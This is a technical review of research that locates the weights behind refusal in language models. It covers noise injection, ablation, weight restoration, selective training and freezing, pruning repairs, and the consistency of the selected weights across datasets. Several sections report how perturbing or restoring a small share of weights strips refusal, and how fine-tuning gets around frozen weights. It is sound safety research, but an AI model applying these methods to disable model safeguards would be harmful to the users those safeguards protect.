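| Qwen3-30B | 3.2 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 24.2 |
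| Qwen3-235B | 9.1 | 9.4 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base version | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 78.5 |

Adding noise to randomly chosen weights had almost no effect, so the noise was too mild to ruin a model by itself. Every score did better than random selection on every instruction-tuned model, and ESI did much better than the others. On Llama3-8B, adding noise to the top 0.1% of weights by ESI raised attack success to 42.4%, more than adding it to ten times as many weights chosen by SNIP. SNIP and Wanda differed by only about three prompts out of 400 on that model.

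The last row shows a base model, which has had no explicit safety training and so has little refusal to disturb. The scores based on refusal texts or on activity found almost nothing there, but ESI still raised attack success by 23 points. ESI targets the rating of whatever the model writes, and that rating varies a good deal in a model that answers about half of all harmful requests.

It matters how large the noise was for each weight, because the scores assume different things about how far a weight moves. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the model's safety with respect to weight $i$, and let $\epsilon_i$ be the noise added to it, with standard deviation $s_i$. To first order, the change in safety is

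$$\Delta S \approx \sum_i g_i\,\epsilon_i .$$

If the noise terms are independent, the typical size of this sum is $\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2 s_i^2}$. The most disruptive choice is therefore the weights with the largest $s_i|g_i|$. Which score comes closest to selecting these weights depends on the noise.

| Size of the noise | Best score to first order | Which score has this form |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all weights | $\lvert g_i\rvert$ | Plain gradient |
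| In proportion to the spread of weights in the matrix | $\sigma_i\lvert g_i\rvert$ | ESI |
| In proportion to the weight's own size | $\lvert\theta_i g_i\rvert$ | SNIP |

Qi and colleagues don't state the size of the noise or how they scaled it. If they scaled it by each matrix's standard deviation, the test favours ESI by construction. The results suggest that this can't fully explain ESI's lead. SNIP and the plain gradient both use the likelihood of refusals and differ mainly in the multiplier, and their results in the table differ by at most 7 points, whereas ESI leads SNIP by 13 to 23 points. Unless the multiplier matters far more for ESI than for the other two, most of ESI's lead comes from its target, the judge's rating. Repeating the test with all three kinds of noise would settle whether it does.

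The formula also shows that the experiment tests something slightly different from what the scores predict. Noise centred on zero is as likely to raise a weight as to lower it, so its average first-order effect on safety is zero, however large the gradients are. Yet noise on high-scoring weights made every instruction-tuned model less safe. Part of the explanation may be that models which already refuse most requests have little room to become safer. The rest must come from higher-order effects, as when a weight is already well tuned and moving it in either direction makes refusal less reliable. The test therefore shows that safety is sensitive to the chosen weights, but not which of them support refusal and which oppose it, so it suits scores that discard the sign. Zeroing both kinds of weight can have effects that offset each other, whereas noise disrupts both kinds.

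Qi and colleagues did not measure utility after adding noise, but their scoring of replies gives some evidence about it. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning the reply completely fulfilled the harmful request, counted as a success, so broken text wouldn't qualify. With noise on the weights chosen by ESI, Llama3-8B still wrote full answers to 59% of the requests, so it must have kept much of its general ability.

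The same strictness makes the comparison between scores harder to interpret. If noise on Wanda's top weights ended refusal but also garbled many replies, the garbled replies would count as failed attacks. Wanda would then appear to have missed the weights behind refusal, even though its top weights included them along with many others. This is a realistic possibility, since removing the top Wanda or SNIP weights ruined accuracy in Wei and colleagues' models. Measuring each noisy model's perplexity would show whether ESI is better at finding safety weights or at avoiding general ones.

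The random weights were also not matched to the selected ones by location. They came from the whole model, while ESI's totals were highest in the value projections of the middle layers. In Llama3-8B, the value projections hold only about 2% of the weights in the blocks, so a random selection includes few of them. Noise on any weights in those matrices might weaken refusal, in which case ESI would have found the right matrices but not necessarily the right weights inside them.

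### Adding refusal, with controls in the same layers

Eswar and colleagues used controls that address this problem. Their edit increases refusal by zeroing rows that promote compliance with harmful requests. For each type of harm, they counted how many rows layer-wise relevance propagation had selected in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They then made three control edits, each zeroing that number of random rows in each layer. If the score had found the right layers but not the right rows within them, the controls should have worked about as well as the selected rows.

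The table shows the share of harmful prompts refused after each edit, followed by two harmful side effects of zeroing the selected rows. The unedited model refused 30% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, which are written to look harmful, and solved 51% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

| Type of harm | Rows zeroed | Refusal, selected rows | Refusal, random rows | Refusal on OR-Bench-Hard | GSM8K accuracy |
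|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% | 78% | 29% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% | 88% | 19% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% | 68% | 23% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% | 62% | 0% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% | 68% | 0% |

On hateful prompts, zeroing the selected rows led to 54 points more refusal than zeroing random ones. About 33 of those points are an increase over the unedited model, which already refused 48.8% of these prompts. The other 21 arise because zeroing random rows lowered refusal. The comparison with the unedited model measures the effect of the edit, and the comparison with random rows shows that the effect depends on which rows the score selected within each layer.

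The controls match the selected rows by layer but not by importance for ordinary language. The selection penalizes rows that matter for predicting text, and the random choice doesn't, so the controls probably did more general damage. In a separate run, zeroing 2% of rows at random raised the model's perplexity to 32, compared with 13 for the same share of selected rows. Random rows with similar language scores would be a better control.

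The problem is worst for medical and legal prompts. The selected rows have their largest lead over the controls on medical prompts, about 77 points, but this result is among the least informative in the table. With 10% of its rows removed, the model could no longer solve a single mathematics problem. The control models were probably even more damaged, and if a model writes nonsense, a classifier won't recognise it as a refusal.

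The side effects also indicate what kind of rows the score found. After the edit for hate, the model refused only 0.4% of the ordinary harmless prompts that Eswar and colleagues matched to the harmful ones. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, refusal rose by 48 points, more than it rose on the hateful prompts. The edit seems to have made the model more reluctant to answer anything that looks harmful, without making it better at recognising harm. If the score had found the rows that detect harm, the edit should have widened the gap in refusal rates between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes.

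Eswar and colleagues argue that the edit did more than teach the model to begin its replies like refusals, because it also increased refusal on SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 categories of harmful request. But after the edit for crime, the model refused 86% of the relevant SORRY-Bench prompts with the selected rows zeroed and 84% with random rows zeroed. Although the random rows in this comparison were not matched by layer, the small difference weakens SORRY-Bench as evidence that the rows chosen by score were the right ones for crime. The main support is therefore the controls on the original prompts.

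Experiments meant to weaken refusal also need controls. Eswar and colleagues tried a third way of choosing rows, zeroing those with high average activity, a measure with no particular connection to refusal. Refusal of hateful prompts fell from 48.8% to 12.4%, while perplexity stayed at 13. Mathematics accuracy also fell, but someone who looked only at refusal and perplexity might have concluded that activity locates the weights behind refusal. The more likely explanation, which they also give, is that refusal and many other abilities rely on some of the very active rows.

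A more general concern is that zeroing can put a network into a state that never occurred in training, and the resulting behaviour may reflect that unusual state more than the role of the missing rows. Eswar and colleagues reply that their controls involve the same kind of disturbance and don't increase refusal in the same way. This is a good answer to the claim that any zeroing in those layers would have worked, but different sets of rows could still put the model into different unusual states, some of which happen to increase refusal.

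Which attribution method worked better depended on the model. On the two smaller Llama models, integrated gradients added more refusal than relevance propagation in nine of ten comparisons. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each method was ahead on about half the types of harm. The evidence that particular rows matter comes only from relevance propagation on Llama-3.1-8B, because no other combination of method and model had matched controls.

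### Returning weights to earlier values

Replacing the chosen weights with their values from before post-training is less artificial than setting them to zero, because every value comes from a working model. The resulting mixture of old and new values can still be unlike any combination that occurred in training.

Arora and colleagues used this method to compare their learned ranking with expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients. They gave both scores the same target and used each to select 1% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B. The harmfulness score in the table is a StrongREJECT judge's rating, from 0 to 100, of how useful the replies to harmful requests are.

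| | Harmfulness score | Harmful replies on SORRY-Bench | Instruction following (IFEval) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.6 | 27.1% | 74.7% | 81.0% |
| Expected gradients | 59.5 | 95.8% | 47.5% | 76.5% |
| Learned ranking | 84.0 | 99.3% | 71.7% | 79.5% |

On SORRY-Bench, which played no part in the training, refusal almost disappeared whether the weights were chosen by expected gradients or by the learned ranking. The main difference is in side effects. Instruction following fell by 27 points with expected gradients and by 3 with the learned ranking. Part of the learned ranking's lead in the harmfulness score may have the same cause, because that score depends on the quality of the answers as well as on the absence of refusals. The base model, which wasn't trained to refuse, scored only 52.7.

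Results on a model with about 1 billion weights point the same way. Restoring 2% of its weights, chosen by expected gradients, cut mathematics accuracy from 29.5% to 10.5%, while restoring the same share chosen by the learned ranking left it at 28.5%. In these tests, learning the ranking helped mostly by leaving out weights that other abilities need. It did so even though the training target didn't explicitly measure those abilities, perhaps because a damaged model also writes less useful answers to harmful requests. The comparison doesn't include random groups of weights, so it doesn't show how much of either score's effect comes from its choice of layers.

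### Sufficiency is not necessity

Even a well-controlled removal leaves open how the chosen weights relate to refusal. Take the redundant pair from the SNIP section and add a third weight, so that refusal has strength

$$R = c\cdot\min(1,\ a+b), \qquad a = b = c = 1.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ each recognise harmful requests, and $c$ is a weight that the model needs to write any reply at all.

| Weights removed | Refusal strength |
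|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0 |
| $c$ | 0 |

Removing $a$ and $b$ together is sufficient to end refusal, but it isn't necessary, because removing $c$ also ends it. Refusal survives the loss of $a$ or $b$ alone, so neither weight is necessary for refusal by itself. The pair isn't sufficient to produce refusal either, because it also needs $c$. "These weights are responsible for refusal" could mean that removing them is sufficient to end refusal, that removing them is necessary to end it, that each weight is necessary for refusal, or that the weights together are sufficient to produce it. A single removal experiment supports only the first meaning.

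A utility test helps identify $c$, because removing it would also ruin the model's other replies. A matched control helps rule out the possibility that removing any two weights from the same layer would have had the same effect. Neither check can show whether $a$ and $b$ are the only weights that detect harm, or whether a larger set containing them also includes weights with no role. For example, removing 100 weights could end refusal even if 90 of them were irrelevant.

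Eswar and colleagues claim that their rows are sufficient, but not that they are necessary, since integrated gradients and relevance propagation chose mostly different rows and both sets worked. Wei and colleagues go further by calling their safety-only sets the regions critical for safety. Their removals imply that refusal in those models relied on at least some of the removed weights, but not that it relied on all of them or that no other set of the same size would have worked.

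Two further experiments would narrow down which weights refusal depends on. The first would put the removed weights back in small groups to see which groups restore refusal, and so identify the irrelevant weights. The second would leave the original set in place, exclude it from the ranking, and remove the next-best set of the same size. If refusal ends again, the original set was one of several whose removal would end refusal.

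## Testing the scores by training, freezing or restoring the chosen weights

If a score finds the weights that refusal depends on, training those weights should add refusal quickly, and freezing them should protect refusal while the model learns something else. Researchers have tried both, and have also used scores to repair models that lost some of their safety through pruning or fine-tuning. As with ablation, a good result is weak evidence for a score unless the same method works less well on weights chosen at random or by another score.

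### Training only the selected 1%

Qi and colleagues started with the base versions of three models. They ranked the weights by ESI, their score based on a safety judge's rating, and trained only the top 1% for 100 steps on 800 harmful requests with safe replies. The replies came from R1-Safety, a dataset in which each refusal includes the reasoning behind it. The table gives the attack success rate in percent on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of harmful requests disguised with several jailbreak tactics at once.

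| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 67.6 | 62.5 |
| Random 1% of weights | 66.9 | 59.8 | 55.6 |
| LoRA | 52.1 | 49.5 | 43.8 |
| SN-Tune, 1% of weights | 50.9 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SafeLoRA | 46.5 | 42.7 | 37.4 |
| Top 1% by ESI | 26.5 | 14.7 | 19.1 |
| All weights | 25.0 | 13.2 | 17.6 |

SN-Tune trains the rows and columns whose removal most changes the model's internal vectors on harmful requests. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices that it adds to them. SafeLoRA restricts those additions to directions in which safety training changed an official version of the same model.

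ESI did far better than random selection, and across the three models, two training sets and two benchmarks, it was never more than 1.6 points behind training every weight. On Llama3-8B, more than twice as many WildJailbreak attacks succeeded after SN-Tune as after ESI, though both trained the same number of weights. But SN-Tune selects whole rows and columns, so the comparison doesn't show whether ESI's advantage comes from its formula or from choosing weights individually.

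The size of the gap over random selection depends partly on how short the training was. The optimiser, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, whether its gradient is large or small. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the training loss and $T$ is the set of trainable weights, one step lowers the loss by about

$$\eta \sum_{i \in T} |g_i| .$$

The learning rate was 0.00002 and fell during training, so no weight could change by much more than 0.001 in total. Under that limit, training a random 1% of weights, most of them with small gradients, can't change a model's behaviour much. With more steps or a higher learning rate, random selection might match ESI. Training a random 5% of weights helped somewhat, but attack success on HarmBench was still above 20% on two of the models, compared with about 6% for ESI.

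Qi and colleagues tested GMT, SNIP and Wanda only by adding noise, so we don't know whether ESI is better than these scores at choosing weights to train. The most important missing comparison is with GMT, the plain-gradient score, which was designed for that purpose.

The experiment identifies weights through which brief training can add refusal to a base model. It does not locate existing refusal, because base models have little of it. A safety-trained model might rely on other weights to refuse.

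Training so few weights did seem to preserve other abilities. Full training lowered two models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and coding, while training the top 1% of weights by ESI hardly changed them. These were instruction-tuned models rather than the base versions in the table. The comparison also did not include training a random 1% of the weights, so the benefit may come from training few weights, regardless of which ones.

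### Two conflicting results on freezing

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless examples can weaken its refusals. Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the weights with the highest safety scores would prevent this. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca and measured the attack success rate on plain harmful requests.

| Share of the model's weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
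|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With 50 or more training examples, freezing up to 48% of the weights gave no protection, and freezing 67% gave very little. Freezing did help with 10 examples, but Wei and colleagues didn't compare this with freezing random weights. Freezing any half of a model slows its learning, so the benefit may have nothing to do with the score.

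Qi and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They trained three instruction-tuned models on news classification, medical questions or school mathematics for about 1,000 steps, updating only the 10% of weights with the lowest ESI scores. The results for Llama3-8B trained on mathematics are typical.

| Weights trained | Mathematics accuracy | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak |
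|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 15.0% | 30.5% |
| Random 10% | 77.8% | 26.1% | 47.1% |
| Lowest 10% by ESI | 78.0% | 15.6% | 32.3% |

Across all nine combinations of model and task, training the lowest-scored weights raised attack success on HarmBench by 0.1 to 1.1 points, while training random weights raised it by 9 to 11 points. The models learned the tasks about equally well either way.

Wei and colleagues froze the top-ranked weights and trained everything else, including all the weights in the middle of the ranking, whereas Qi and colleagues trained only the bottom tenth and froze the other 90%. In their random control, Qi and colleagues also froze 90% of the weights, but the model still lost much of its safety. Their result therefore depended on which weights they trained and can't be explained by the number they froze.

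A rough calculation shows how both results could be right. Suppose every trainable weight moves by the same amount. To first order, the largest possible change in safety is then proportional to the sum of the absolute values of safety's gradients with respect to those weights. Suppose also that the gradients follow a normal distribution, and that researchers freeze the weights whose gradients are largest in absolute value.

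| Share of weights frozen | Share of total gradient size left trainable |
|---|---|
| Largest 50% | 20% |
| Largest 70% | 7% |
| Largest 90% | 0.8% |
| Random 90% | 10% |

Freezing the half of the weights with the most influence on safety removes about four-fifths of that influence, but the remaining fifth may be enough to undo refusal if training pushes hard in that direction. If so, many weights with a small influence on refusal can together do as much damage as a few with a large one. Freezing the most influential 90% leaves less than a tenth of the influence that freezing a random 90% leaves.

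Wei and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. That may also happen, but their results don't require it.

Their scores were also less suited to freezing. SNIP and Wanda both multiply by the weight's size, which matters for ablation but not for a training step. For example, if one weight is 0.001 with a gradient of 0.5 and another is 0.05 with a gradient of 0.1, SNIP scores the second ten times as high, so it is frozen first. But moving the first weight by 0.001 changes the loss five times as much as moving the second by the same amount. Ranking by SNIP or Wanda therefore leaves many small but sensitive weights free to change.

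Other differences are harder to assess. Fine-tuning did much more damage in Wei and colleagues' experiment, raising attack success from about zero to over 90%. Their keyword judge also counts replies as successful attacks far more readily than Qi and colleagues' judge does. The two experiments also used different models and training data. The missing experiment would fine-tune one model on Alpaca four times, each time training only the 10% of weights with the lowest ESI, SNIP or Wanda scores, or a random 10%.

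Qi and colleagues included one other method with the same 10% budget, RSN-Tune. They describe it as training safety-related weights that don't overlap with those needed for general ability, and freezing the rest. Training Llama3-8B on mathematics raised attack success on HarmBench by 9.6 points with RSN-Tune, slightly less than the 11.1 points with random weights. Training safety-related weights should damage safety more than training random ones, so either RSN-Tune's weights have no special role in safety, or training doesn't easily disrupt that role.

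### Restoring weights lost in pruning

Pruning a model to make it smaller can remove weights that refusal depends on, because it keeps the weights that matter for ordinary tasks. In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) try to repair this damage in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Their method restores a very small number of the pruned weights in two steps.

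The first step is to look for attention heads that matter for safety by shrinking each head's query, key or value weights almost to zero and measuring how much the model's internal activity on harmful requests changes direction. The heads that cause the largest changes go on to the second step.

Within those heads, they score each weight on harmful requests with refusals and on harmless requests with ordinary answers. A weight returns to its original value if it meets three conditions:

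1. Pruning removed it because its utility score was too low.
2. Its safety score is high.
3. Its utility score isn't at the very bottom.

In one of their settings, pruning removed the half of the weights with the lowest utility scores. The method then restored the removed weights that outranked at least 65% of the others on safety and at least 30% on utility. Wei and colleagues' set difference also selects weights that rank high on safety but not on utility. It has no minimum for utility, however, which here favours weights that also help with ordinary tasks.

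Li and colleagues tried three scores on Qwen2.5-VL, a model with about 7 billion weights. One of them, SparseGPT, applies Hassibi and Stork's score to the change in a layer's output. The unpruned model's average attack success rate was 1.88%.

| Score | Attack success after pruning | Attack success after restoring | Share of lost safety recovered | Weights restored per million pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
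| SNIP | 6.36% | 4.17% | 49% | 15 |
| Wanda | 14.47% | 11.02% | 27% | 2 |
| SparseGPT | 3.10% | 2.68% | 34% | 13 |

The results don't show that SNIP, Wanda or SparseGPT is better than the others at choosing which weights to restore. Each score was used both to prune the model and to choose the weights to restore, so the three repairs began with different amounts of damage. The SNIP repair also restored over seven times as many weights as the Wanda repair. SNIP recovered the largest share of safety, but Wanda reduced attack success the most, by 3.45 points, against 2.19 for SNIP and 0.42 for SparseGPT. The two benchmarks have fewer than 1,000 requests between them, so SparseGPT's improvement amounts to about four replies. A fair test would start from a single pruned model and restore equally many weights by each score, with a control that restores randomly chosen pruned weights from the same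 heads.

Without that control, it is also unclear whether the method finds weights specific to safety. On Qwen2-VL with 60% of its weights removed, the repair raised average utility from 48.17 to 63.37 but lowered attack success only from 27.05% to 25.61%. The restored weights evidently improved the model's general ability more than its refusals.

Li and colleagues also restored every pruned weight in the selected heads, and safety recovered slightly less than when they restored only the chosen weights. They take this as a sign that some weights harm safety, but on the 500 requests in this test, the difference was two replies for one model and one reply for the other. The test is more convincing as evidence that, in Qwen2.5-VL, restoring the few chosen weights worked about as well as restoring hundreds of times as many.

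### Undoing harmful changes after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes weights instead of deleting them, so repairing refusal afterwards requires a different method. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes one called IRR (identify, remove and recalibrate), which reverses the changes most likely to have weakened refusal and keeps the others.

To find harmful changes, IRR compares the safety-trained model with a version that has lost its safety training. The difference gives each weight a safe direction. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the safety-trained model and 0.47 in the other, its safe direction is upward. A change made by fine-tuning on mathematics is then a candidate for removal if it lowers the weight to 0.49, but stays if it raises the weight to 0.52.

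IRR then ranks the candidate weights by their Fisher information on refusals and restores the highest-ranked share to their original values. Finally, it adjusts the remaining weights to make up for lost performance on the new task, using the inverse Hessian much as Hassibi and Stork did.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on three tasks and then applied IRR. In the table, safety is the share of replies that a trained judge labeled harmless.

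| Task | Safety on harmful requests, before and after | Safety under jailbreak attacks, before and after | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80.1%, 99.6% | 35.3%, 79.7% | 43.1%, 42.9% |
| Code | 70.0%, 99.0% | 27.4%, 81.1% | 19.0%, 19.0% |
| Chinese | 90.1%, 98.8% | 56.2%, 85.3% | 36.9%, 37.1% |

An alternative method, RESTA, moves all the weights in the safe direction rather than a selected subset. It restored about as much safety, but accuracy fell to 14.9% on code and 33.0% on Chinese. Selecting weights therefore helps mainly by preserving what the model has just learned.

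In Wu and colleagues' ablations, reversing random changes instead of the selected ones lost much more task accuracy for a given gain in safety. Skipping the final adjustment made little difference, but ranking by Fisher information without checking the direction of each change lost a lot of accuracy. This is good evidence for keeping the sign, which SNIP and ESI discard. But Wu and colleagues didn't try SNIP or Wanda in place of Fisher information, so their results don't show whether another importance score would have worked as well.

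IRR also restores too many weights for a successful repair to show that refusal depends on a small set of them. For the results in the table, it reversed 60% of the candidate changes for mathematics, 10% for code and 80% for Chinese. If about half of all changes went against the safe direction, it returned roughly 30% of the model's weights to their old values for mathematics and 40% for Chinese.

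### Pruning weights tied to unsafe output

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, try to make a model safer by deleting weights that contribute to harmful answers. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks ("winning tickets") that could perform as well as the full network if trained alone. They propose that models also contain unsafe tickets, subnetworks left over from pretraining that produce harmful output.

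The method collects safe and unsafe replies from the model itself, computes response-only Wanda scores on each group, and divides the unsafe score by the safe one. As the Wanda section showed, all the weights in a column have nearly the same ratio, so the method in effect disconnects whole inputs. In practice it pruned only the attention output projection and the second layer of the MLP. Removing a column from that MLP layer disconnects one activation unit. The "ticket" is therefore closer to a set of activation units and attention outputs than to a scattered set of single weights.

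Si and colleagues prune in rounds, removing 10% of one matrix at a time until they have removed about 3% of the weights. The greedy version picks the matrix with the highest total score. The beam-search version tries several matrices in each round and keeps the edits that best preserve safe replies while making unsafe ones less likely. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B. Another language model rated the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10.

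| | Unsafe replies | Over-refusal | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| All matrices pruned equally, in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Greedy search | 1.7% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Beam search | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

The edit nearly eliminated unsafe replies, but over-refusal doubled. As with the rows that Eswar and colleagues removed, the model seems to have become more reluctant in general rather than better at recognising harm. Over-refusal also rose in Gemma-7B, from 42.5% to 65.0%, but it fell from 43.0% to 24.3% in a version of Llama 3 whose safety training later fine-tuning had weakened.

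All three pruning methods in the table used the same score, so the large differences between them come from the search. Pruning every matrix equally ruined the model's ordinary answers, while concentrating on a few matrices largely preserved them. Si and colleagues didn't compare the score with SNIP, weight size or random choice. Removing random columns from the same matrices would show whether the score identifies the right inputs or whether most of the benefit comes from searching for the right matrices.

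## Does one score pick the same weights from different data?

Most of the experiments in the last two sections chose weights using a single collection of harmful requests. Anyone who wants to freeze or protect those weights needs to know whether another collection would have picked out the same ones. Wei and colleagues drew their calibration data several times but did not compare the resulting weights. Li and colleagues made that comparison for SNIP, Wanda and three other methods.

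### Three criteria, ten datasets

They argue that a set of weights counts as a "safety region" only if it meets three criteria:

- **Reliability:** changing the region changes how the model responds to harmful requests.
- **Locality:** changing the region leaves the model's other abilities alone.
- **Convergent identifiability:** different safety datasets, even ones about different kinds of harm, lead to the same region.

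Earlier work had tested the first two, at least in part, but not the third. To test SNIP and Wanda, Li and colleagues built ten datasets of 128 harmful requests, each request paired with a short refusal. One came from AdvBench, as in Wei and colleagues' experiments. The other nine came from the most severe requests in PKU-SafeRLHF, a larger public collection. They selected the top-scoring weights for each dataset and measured the IoU of all ten sets together. Then they removed the top utility weights, identified with the same filtered Alpaca data that Wei and colleagues used, and measured the IoU again.

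| Model | SNIP | SNIP without utility weights | Wanda | Wanda without utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.28–0.42 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.25–0.33 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.30–0.42 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.56–0.69 | 0.28–0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.35–0.46 | 0.21–0.26 | 0.57–0.69 | 0.26–0.37 |

Each range covers several cutoffs. On the Llama models, the lower figure for the full sets comes from the top 1% of weights and the higher one from the top 9%. Drawing a different AdvBench sample made little difference, with a standard deviation of at most 0.01 over five draws.

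Li and colleagues call this overlap low to moderate and conclude that the methods find patterns specific to each dataset rather than a stable safety region. They add that their result concerns the consistency of the methods and doesn't refute the evidence that the methods work in particular settings.

### How strict is a ten-way overlap?

The numerator of the IoU of ten sets includes only weights that are in all ten, so a weight in nine sets lowers the score as much as a weight in just one.

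If ten sets of 100 weights all share the same 80 weights, and each set's other 20 appear in no other set, the union contains 80 + 200 = 280 weights and the IoU is 80/280, or 0.29. Ten sets that share only 31 weights can have the same IoU. This happens when each set draws its other 69 weights from a pool of about 77, and every weight in the pool is missing from just one set.

These examples are the two extremes. If $J$ is the ten-way IoU and $c$ is the share of each set that all ten have in common, then

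$$\frac{10J}{9+J} \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{10J}{1+9J}.$$

The upper limit applies when every weight outside the common core appears in only one set, which gives $J = c/(c + 10(1-c))$, and the lower limit applies when every such weight appears in nine sets.

The ten-way IoU also sets a lower limit on the average overlap between two sets. A weight that appears in $m$ of the ten sets is shared by $m(m-1)/2$ of the 45 pairs. For an IoU of 0.29, the average overlap is smallest when the weights outside the core each appear in three or four sets, and two sets then share 67% of their weights on average. The table shows both calculations for Llama-2-7B-chat.

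| Selection | Ten-way IoU | Share of each set common to all ten | Share common to two sets, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, top 1% | 0.29 | 31–80% | at least 67% |
| SNIP, top 9% | 0.42 | 45–88% | at least 76% |
| Wanda, top 1% | 0.57 | 60–93% | at least 85% |
| Wanda, top 9% | 0.72 | 74–96% | at least 91% |
| SNIP without utility weights, lowest result | 0.17 | 19–67% | at least 54% |
| Wanda without utility weights, lowest result | 0.27 | 29–79% | at least 65% |

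The agreement is therefore better than it looks from the headline numbers. A developer who froze the top 1% of weights that SNIP found with one dataset would typically cover at least two thirds of those it found with another. It is unclear whether that is enough, because fine-tuning can undo refusal by changing weights that each influence it only slightly.

Chance can't explain this agreement. If each set contained a random share $q$ of the weights, the expected ten-way IoU would be about

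$$\frac{q^{10}}{1-(1-q)^{10}},$$

which is roughly $10^{-19}$ for the top 1%. This is a very easy standard to beat, because SNIP and Wanda both multiply by the weight's size, which is the same whatever the data. Utility data provide a harder comparison. In Wei and colleagues' experiments on the same model, the top 1% of weights for safety and the top 1% for utility had an IoU of 0.23. For two safety datasets, the average must be at least 0.50. SNIP therefore responds to something that the safety datasets have in common and that ordinary instructions lack.

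That common element could be the wording of the refusals. Li and colleagues describe the refusals in their data as largely uniform in meaning. This uniformity matters most for Wanda if they kept Wei and colleagues' rule of measuring activity only at response tokens. The measured tokens would then be much the same few words in all ten datasets, preceded by different requests, and high agreement would be expected.

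One of their research questions is whether the overlap converges as more datasets are added. IoU isn't a good measure for this, because it can keep falling even if the common core never changes. In the example with 80 common weights, IoU is 0.67 for two sets, 0.29 for ten and 0.04 for a hundred. The share of each set that belongs to the core would be a better measure.

### Why removing utility weights lowers the overlap

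Removing the same utility weights from all ten sets lowers the IoU only if the weights common to all ten are more likely than the others to be utility weights. With both cutoffs at 1% on Llama-2-7B-chat, the IoU fell from 0.29 to 0.20 for SNIP and from 0.57 to 0.31 for Wanda. A weight in all ten SNIP sets was therefore only about 60% as likely to survive the removal as a weight in some but not all of them. For Wanda, it was about a third as likely.

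Weight size alone could also produce the pattern that Li and colleagues attribute to entanglement between safety and utility. A very large weight tends to enter all ten safety sets and the utility set. Subtracting the utility set therefore tends to remove the largest weights, and more of those left are close to the safety cutoff, where small differences between samples decide which ones get in. With Wanda, a small change in one input's activity can also move many weights in or out at once, because all the weights in a column have the same ratio of safety score to utility score.

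Whatever the cause, the lower figures are the relevant ones for localisation, because researchers usually ablate the safety-only set. That set also depends most on the choice of data.

### New samples, new sources and new topics

The same score can select different weights from two datasets because the datasets are different samples from one source, come from different sources, or cover different kinds of harm. Li and colleagues provide some evidence on each possibility.

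To separate the effects of sampling and source, they added datasets one at a time, using SafeNeuron, which selects whole rows and columns, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Adding the ninth PKU-SafeRLHF sample last lowered the safety-only IoU by 3.3%, while adding SafeNeuron's original dataset last lowered it by 23.7%. Both orders end at 0.19, so the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples alone must have had an IoU of about 0.25. Most of the disagreement therefore arose between samples from one source, although their average meaning was nearly identical. Changing the source had a smaller but clear effect. Pairs of sets that included the original dataset's set had an IoU at least 0.10 lower than pairs that did not.

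To test the effect of topic, they ran SNIP and Wanda on five datasets, each covering one kind of harm: cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking or violence. They used text embeddings to measure how similar in meaning the requests in each pair of datasets were, and correlated this similarity with the overlap of the selected weights on the two Llama-2 models.

| Score and model | Correlation | p-value |
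|---|---|---|
| SNIP, Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.51–0.55 | 0.10–0.13 |
| SNIP, Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.67–0.68 | 0.03 |
| Wanda, both models | 0.74–0.77 | 0.01 |

The score picked more similar weights when the datasets covered similar topics. The evidence is limited because five topics make only ten pairs. Each topic appears in four of those pairs, so they aren't independent and the p-values probably overstate the certainty. For SafeNeuron, with twelve topics and 66 pairs, the correlation between topic similarity and weight similarity was only 0.12 to 0.28.

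A score that picks different weights for different topics is not necessarily flawed. A model may use partly different weights to recognise a drug recipe and a threat of violence. If it does, the third criterion is too strict, because the correct set of weights varies with the topic.

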